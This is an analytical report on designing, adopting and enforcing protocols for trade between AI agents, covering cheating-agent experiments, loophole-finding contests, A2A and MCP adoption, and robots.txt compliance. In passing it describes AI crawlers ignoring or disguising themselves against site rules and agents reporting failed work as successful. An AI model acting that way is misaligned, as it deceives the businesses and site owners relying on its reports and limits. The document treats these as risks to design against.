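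Ng and Shen say that contracting collapsed, and trades did fall 78%, from 12,563 with talk alone to 2,717 with contracts. But honest agents earned only about 7% less, so each contract probably moved more goods than an ordinary trade. In the last 50 rounds, when almost half of the traders were cheats, honest agents earned slightly more with contracts than with talk alone. Contracts may be worth using only where cheats are common. Couriers that already trust each other could skip them for routine parcels and, for everything else, use one standard contract with a penalty that grows with the size of the delivery.

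### What neither study tests

In both studies, software made every payment and carried out every mediated move. Real enforcers are slower and make mistakes, which weakens the deterrent. Testers should therefore make some payments fail, put false entries in the log and switch the mediator off without warning, to find out how much failure the protocol can tolerate.

The stakes were only points. Testers can raise the stakes without changing which action is best by multiplying every payoff by the same factor, as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that multiplying the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 3 or by 10 did not qualitatively change the models' choices. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody loses money when an agent loses points. When real money is involved, the companies themselves will respond by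 spending more on finding loopholes.

The tested models are also out of date. The strongest in CoopEval date from late 2025, and all of Ng and Shen's agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, which is older. Weak models caused much of the trouble with mediators, so newer models may handle mediators better, but they may also be better at exploiting gaps in a contract. Companies should repeat the tests whenever a member switches to a new model.

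The most serious omission is that no company redesigned its agent after reading the rules. Replicator dynamics can only select among the agents it starts with, so CoopEval could not have produced a seventh model built to exploit the winning contract. When Ng and Shen revised their attackers, the effect on honest agents went from a 14% gain to a 13.3% loss. But those attackers were designed to do harm, whereas a competitor would design its agent to make money and would have good reason to keep the market running.

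Protocol designers can fill this gap with a contest. They publish the rules and the recommended agent, and pay outside teams according to how much the teams' agents earn against it. After each round, the teams see the results and try again, and the designers close the loopholes the teams found. Asking for strategies in code, as Willis and colleagues did, makes the contest cheaper because the designers can read each entry and replay it thousands of times without calling a language model.

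The contest should continue until the best new agent earns hardly more than the recommended one, and the prizes have to be large enough that entrants search for loopholes as hard as companies will. Suppose a loophole is worth 30 cents a deal and a large courier makes 10,000 deals a month. The courier could profitably spend just under $3,000 a month looking for it, so a contest with a $500 prize would probably end before anyone had searched as hard as the courier will.

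## Getting competing companies to adopt the protocol and keep to it

A protocol that survives the contest can still fail because too few companies use it. A company makes three separate decisions about a new protocol. The first is whether to support it publicly, which takes little more than a logo and a quote for the press release. The second is whether to implement it, which takes engineers. The third is whether to obey the rules that cost the company money each time they apply, such as a rule to send accurate data when false data would earn more.

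A company can support a shared message format and still refuse other companies' agents. Amazon's cloud division publicly supports A2A, the open standard for messages between agents. Amazon's shop nevertheless blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). Amazon broke no promise, because supporting A2A doesn't oblige a company to accept anyone's messages.

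### When adoption pays

Suppose ten companies are considering a protocol. Adopting it costs 4, and an adopter gains 1 from every other company that adopts, which economists call a network effect. A company that adopts along with k others gets k − 4, and a company that stays out gets 0. An adopter therefore breaks even if four others adopt and comes out ahead only if at least five do.

If all ten adopt, each gets 9 − 4 = 5, while a company that stayed out would get 0. If nobody adopts, a company that adopted alone would get −4. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but the companies are better off by 50 in total if all adopt. Partial adoption is unstable because the remaining companies gain by joining a group of five or more, and the members of a smaller group lose money.

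Each company's choice depends on how many of the others it expects to adopt. If it thinks each of the other nine has a 40% chance of adopting, it expects 3.6 adopters and stays out. At 50%, it expects 4.5 and adopts.

The result changes if companies that stay out share the benefit, as they would if the protocol's main product were a public list of agents that have cheated. If outsiders gain as much from each adopter as members do, a company saves 4 by staying out, whatever the others do. The ten companies are then in a social dilemma, and companies would leave even if all ten had adopted the protocol. The table shows what happens when outsiders get only part of the benefit.

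| Share of the benefit that outsiders get | Other adopters needed before joining pays | What a company gains by joining if the other nine have |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 6 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 60% | Joining never pays | −0.4 |

Protocol designers should therefore reserve as much of the benefit as they can for members. For example, members could get full findings and compensation for losses, while the public sees only the names of violators. This is safest under competition law if any company can join on the same terms.

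### Getting past five

The simplest way to start is with a conditional pledge. Each company promises to adopt once six companies have signed. A company that signs can't end up as one of three lonely adopters, and with six members each already gains 1. Holding out doesn't pay either, because an outsider gets nothing. (The couriers with the traffic sensors had a harder problem, since the one that stayed out of their contract gained the most.)

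Companies that can see each other's decisions may not need the pledge. If they decide one after another and all know the payoffs, the first can adopt knowing that the rest will follow. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that an industry of similar firms won't get stuck with an inferior standard under these conditions, but can when firms are unsure of one another's preferences, as rivals normally are.

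A sponsor could also pay the early adopters. If companies consider only how many others have already joined, the first four need payments of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to break even, the fifth breaks even without payment, and later ones gain as soon as they join. The sponsor spends a total of 10 to create gains of 50.

A large customer can do the same without paying anyone. Suppose a retailer will book deliveries only through the protocol, and its business is worth 5 to each courier. Adopting is then worthwhile for a courier even if no others adopt. If the retailer's business is worth only 2, a courier still needs three others to adopt, instead of five.

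Large companies have had this effect on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a documented way for an application to ask an outside system which operations it offers, call one and get a structured answer. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach, 2026) compares this to Apple's decision to put only USB ports on the iMac in 1998, after which makers of printers and keyboards could hardly ignore USB.

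A buyer's announcement that it will require a protocol isn't enough if the buyer doesn't stick to it. In 1988, the US government published a rule requiring its agencies to buy networking products that followed OSI, a family of international standards. The rule took effect in 1990, but agencies could get waivers, and products that used the internet's protocols already worked. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

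### Who owns the rules

Once a company has paid the 4 to adopt, it can't get the money back. If all ten have adopted, each receives 9, so whoever owns the protocol could charge a fee of 8 and nobody would leave. But a company that expected this fee wouldn't have joined, because it would end up with 9 − 4 − 8 = −3. An owner that wants adopters therefore has to give up the power to exploit them later, for example by handing the protocol to a neutral body.

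Reserving equal numbers of board seats for each part of an industry helps keep a protocol neutral only if those seats are filled. AgenticAdvertising.org, a trade group that promotes a protocol for advertising agents, has a board with ten seats each for marketers, publishers, agencies and technology companies. When it announced the board in 2026, it had filled 22 of the 40 seats, according to Marketing Brew's *Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption*. The technology and publisher seats were full, but the group was short of brands and agencies, and it had none of the major platforms that advertisers use to buy space.

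### Firms that gain by staying out

A common protocol makes it easier for customers and partners to switch, which hurts the company they leave. Suppose one of the ten companies is much larger than the rest and would lose 6 in business to its rivals if it adopted. Its net gain from adopting would be 9 − 4 − 6 = −1, so it stays out. Katz and Shapiro (1985) found in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it.

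Amazon's block fits the pattern. So does JPMorgan Chase's decision in October 2026 to keep outside agents, including Muse, from directly accessing customer accounts, though a bank also has security reasons for this. Help Net Security says that blocking gets harder to keep up as more customers shop through agents, and that lesser-known businesses risk losing sales to competitors that let agents in. But this forecast is partly a sales pitch, because the article announces a product for letting agents in.

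In the example, the other nine companies can go ahead without the large one, and each still gets 8 − 4 = 4. They should design the protocol to work without the large company and give that company no veto, but let it join later under the ordinary terms. If the large company accounts for most of the trade, the protocol may not be worth launching without it, and the nine would need the support of a large customer or a regulator.

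### Two standards at once

Suppose five of the companies have adopted one standard and five have adopted another. Each can deal with four others, so each gets 4 − 4 = 0. A company that switches standards pays another 4 to gain one more partner. A company that keeps its first standard and adds the other also pays another 4, but it gains five partners, which leaves it 1 better off.

Once all five companies in one camp have added the second standard, each gets 9 − 8 = 1. The companies in the other camp can now reach everyone at no extra cost, and each gets 5. Each camp would like the other to give way first, as in the game of Chicken, so they may wait a long time.

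Advertising has two such camps. The standards body IAB Tech Lab backs a protocol called AAMP, and AgenticAdvertising.org backs AdCP. The protocols overlap on 13 functions (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*), and PPC Land found no published timetable for a merger. The chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform says that neither runs at scale. He estimates that building custom connections to the platforms that sell publishers' space takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). If a second standard took another 50 days, supporting both would still take less than half as long as custom work. Companies can therefore manage with two standards, which reduces the pressure on the two bodies to merge.

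Protocols are easier to merge before anyone has spent much on them. By August 2025, IBM had merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, which did a similar job, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. A2A was then about four months old.

### How A2A spread

Google announced A2A with more than 50 partners on 9 April 2025, and that June gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that it was meant to spare companies from writing custom code for every pair of agents from different makers. Ten agents make 45 pairs, but with a common standard each agent needs only one connection.

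Version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026. By April, the Linux Foundation (2026) listed over 150 supporting organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Amazon had built A2A into their cloud platforms, so their customers could use it without writing their own implementation.

In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that already managed MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250. Its director described it as a neutral home, though Google is still one of its key backers, alongside Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. The move may do less to protect a small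 company that fears the big vendors as a group.

A2A's early history follows the adoption example fairly closely. Google recruited partners before launch, gave up ownership within three months and absorbed a rival. But A2A was also easy to adopt. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that neither A2A nor MCP came with licence fees, certification or governance obligations, so their creators kept no authority over how anyone uses them. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba all launched agent platforms that use MCP, though the three run on different processors and in different markets. The three companies probably wouldn't all accept a protocol that required deposits and a judge.

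### Support and use

The number of supporters was reported as "over 150" in both April and August. This number counts announcements of support, and measures of use show more modest adoption.

| What somebody counted | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that support A2A | Over 150 | Support can cost nothing |
| Monthly downloads of the Python software kits, August 2026 | 14 million for A2A, 328 million for MCP | Automated builds download the same file again and again |
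| Providers with a public A2A Agent Card | 421, of which 258 passed a format check | Agents inside companies have no public card |
| MCP servers in a public listing | 78,140, of which 24,806 have a measurable number of installs | An install doesn't show that anyone uses the server |

The download figures come from the website veda.ng, which also counted 803 monthly downloads of A2A's JavaScript package, compared with 198 million for MCP's. The 803 figure depends on which package name the site looked up, so it is probably weak evidence. The 23-fold gap in Python downloads is too large to dismiss and matches what some users report. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data describes a firm that uses MCP heavily but A2A very little so far, because its clients are still building agents that do one job each.

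The Agent Cards, the public files in which agents describe themselves, come from *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue on the directory APIs.io. It reports that 124 cards fail a basic check and another 36 are at an outdated address, and it concludes that the format is fragmenting faster than it is spreading. But the check looks out of date. It fails cards that use "supportedInterfaces", one of the main fields in Rijo's description of the current version, so some of the failed cards may be the newest ones.

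MCP's use is also more concentrated than its listings suggest. According to AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, ten servers account for about 65% of measured installs.

According to a picture caption in Rijo's November 2026 article, only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. The caption doesn't name the firms or explain what counts as use. A model maker may have no reason to run A2A itself, and a firm could offer it to customers without using it internally. The number is plausible given the downloads, but a protocol designer shouldn't base a decision on it.

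None of these measures covers the third decision, whether companies follow the parts of a protocol that are a burden to them. The closest evidence is a late-2025 survey of MCP developers by Zuplo (2026), which sells tools for managing software interfaces. It found that a quarter of MCP servers had no authentication, so anyone who could reach them could use them. Their developers had implemented the part of the protocol that made the servers useful but left out a part that mainly protects other people.

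### What the message standards leave out

MCP connects an agent to tools and data, and A2A connects it to other agents. Under A2A, one agent finds another's card, authenticates and sends a message. It may receive a task in return, which it can track until the other agent completes or rejects it. A task can pause while the first agent supplies more information, so two agents could haggle over a price. But A2A has no rule about when an offer becomes binding or what an agent owes if it breaks a deal.

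The two couriers could use both standards for their route-sharing protocol and would still have to write most of it themselves.

| What the couriers need | What A2A or MCP provides | What they must add |
|---|---|---|
| Find and recognise each other's agents | A card, which the provider can sign | A company that is liable for the agent |
| Declare their parcels | Messages with structured data | A penalty for a false list |
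| Decide who drives | A way to send proposals and answers | The formula for the lottery, and the moment when its result binds them |
| Read the depot's log | A standard way to query it | A duty to keep the log, and a judge who accepts it |
| Confirm delivery | A status that the other agent sets to "completed" | Proof that the parcel arrived |

The last row matters because, under both standards, an agent can report failed work inside a message that counts as successful, as Tamasevicius warns in *A2A vs. MCP*. Software that checks only whether the message arrived will treat the job as done.

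Engineers at the data company Eon ran into some of these gaps when they used A2A to connect several specialist agents to one assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person who had asked a question, or enough information about the sources for someone else to check the answer. The team would choose A2A again, but it was connecting agents inside one company, where nobody gains by hiding who asked.

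Several groups are trying to fill the identity gap. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, finds that the industry has largely settled on A2A and MCP for communication and tools but has no clear winner for showing who an agent is and whom it acts for. The most downloaded attempt, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent but not whom it acts for. Edwards also found that the most heavily announced standards were often not the most heavily used. He runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in describing identity as unsettled, though his comparison uses public data.

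Agents also need a layer for commercial terms. A report by the advertising company ADvendio, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI-to-AI communication could change how ads are bought and sold*, notes that two agents that agree on advertising space may still have to respect an agency's existing contract, negotiated prices and spending commitments. AdCP can run on top of either A2A or MCP. A courier protocol could do the same, so the couriers would not have to invent another message format.

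### A standard that nobody enforces

The web has long had a protocol that is easy to adopt and has no penalties for breaking it. A site owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which parts of the site automated programs may visit. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. The standard states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a program that ignores them can still get the page.

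For years, most large search engines followed these rules. They had little reason not to, because sites wanted visitors from search results and could block an engine that misbehaved. AI crawlers, which collect pages to train models or answer questions, send sites far fewer visitors for the pages they collect. In June 2025, the network company Cloudflare estimated that Google fetched 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Sites lose almost no visitors by blocking such crawlers, so many sites block them, and the crawlers' owners then have more to gain by ignoring the block.

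TollBit, which sells sites a way to charge AI crawlers, says in its *State of the Bots* reports that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from concern about crawlers, but an academic study also found bots ignoring the file's rules. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the rules on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely even checked the file.

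Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a crawler. In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that banned all bots, then asked Perplexity's AI search service about them. The service described their contents. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation and argued that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request isn't a crawler. A protocol for agents needs a definition that settles such cases in advance.

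Site operators and network companies responded by adding the enforcement that robots.txt lacks:

- In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started a trial in which sites could charge them for each page.
- In September 2025, publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing, which lets a site add payment terms to its robots.txt file.
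- In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, and in October JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts.
- In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra published a draft of the Personal Agent Protocol, under which a business can verify an agent's identity and tie a session to that agent.

The law has given robots.txt only limited support. In December 2025, a US federal judge compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign when he dismissed one of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to follow robots.txt, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

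Blocking works, as it did against Symantec's certificates, because a few companies stand between the offender and everyone it wants to reach. But a crawler that gives its real name is the easiest to block, so blocking penalizes honesty and lets disguised crawlers through. To correct this, sites would have to treat anonymous programs worse than named ones, for example by letting them see fewer pages. A signature scheme such as Web Bot Auth can help with this, even though it shows only which agent is asking.

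### Tests that a member can fail

In the adoption example, suppose the 4 that a company pays consists of 1 for the message format and 3 for keeping honest records. A company that skips the records is worth only half as much to its partners. If all ten keep records, each gets 5. If all ten skip them, each gets 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. But a company that skips them while the other nine keep them gets 9 − 1 = 8, so the companies still face a social dilemma even if all ten adopt the message format.

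A conformance test can fix this if a company that fails it loses its partners. Suppose the test catches a company without records with probability d, and a company that is caught gets nothing from the other nine. Skipping the records then yields 9(1 − d) − 1, which is less than 5 when d is above 1/3. The test can therefore miss almost two-thirds of the companies without records, but it has to check behaviour, because a test that looks only at the format of an Agent Card would pass every company in this example.

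The testers should therefore ask, without warning, for a random old record as well as a sample message. They also need to update the test whenever the protocol changes, or they may fail members for following the current rules, as the catalogue of Agent Cards appears to do. A2A had not reached this stage by April 2026, when the Linux Foundation still listed expanded testing among its plans.

### Review dates and exits

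From here on, the costs and gains in the example are yearly. Each of the ten members pays 4 a year and gets 9. If five leave together, the remaining five get only 4 each, which just covers their costs, so they may leave too.

A fixed review date can set off such a collapse, because all the members reconsider whether to stay at the same time, and each wonders what the others will do. The protocol should renew by default at each review, so that members don't face a known last round. Before the review, an auditor should tell each member how much it gained compared with what it would have gained outside the protocol, since a member that was better off joining at launch may no longer be better off staying. A member that has started to lose money can then ask for a change before it gives notice.

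Companies should be able to leave the protocol, but not instantly. Suppose a company thinks it has a 70% chance of gaining 5 a year from the protocol and a 30% chance of losing 12 a year. If joining commits it for a year, it expects 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1 and stays out. If it can leave after three months, it loses only 3 in the bad case, so it expects 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6 and joins. Letting companies leave early can therefore bring in more members than it loses.

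A company might break the rules and then resign to avoid the consequences. A leaving member should therefore remain liable for everything its agents did before it left, and keep its records until the deadline for claims has passed. It should get its deposit back only after that deadline. It should also finish the deals it has already accepted. Requiring three months' notice would give the other members time to find new partners. If several members give notice together, staggering their departures would slow a collapse.

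### Changing the rules

Every long-lived protocol has to change, and members have to redo some of the work of adopting it each time. Version 1.0 of A2A renamed every command in the protocol's most common message format. Tamasevicius notes that an agent on the new version rejects a request copied from an older example. Clients now state which version they use, so the receiving agent can at least return a clear error.

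MCP gives companies more time. Its July 2026 revision marked three features for removal but keeps them valid for at least 12 months. It also replaced the method by which a client and a server first make contact. About a month later, Tamasevicius reported that only 22 of 487 listed servers checked supported the new method. Updates will presumably raise that number, but members of a protocol with penalties need to know which version applies. Each deal should name its version, and a judge should apply that version even if the rules have changed since.

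The voting rule matters as much as the timetable. Suppose six of the ten members can change anything by simple majority, and they vote for a levy that takes 6 a year from each of the other four and gives 4 to each of the six. Each of the four now gets −1, so they leave. The levy ends, and each of the six is left with 5 − 4 = 1, compared with 5 before the vote. The six might not foresee this, and small companies that do may never join.

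Requiring unanimity would prevent six members from imposing a levy on the other four, but it would also give every member a veto, and unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. A threshold of eight out of ten would also prevent the levy, while letting a good change pass despite two objections. Each corporate group should get one vote, for the same reason that it gets one identity.

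Some changes can't wait for a vote. If attackers find a way to forge receipts, a small technical committee should be able to close the gap the same day. The fix should expire after 90 days unless the members approve it. Changes to penalties should apply only to deals made after the change, and members that vote against a change should be able to leave with their deposits before it takes effect. Before changing the incentives, the members should repeat the contest with outside teams, because a new rule can reopen a loophole that the old rules had closed.
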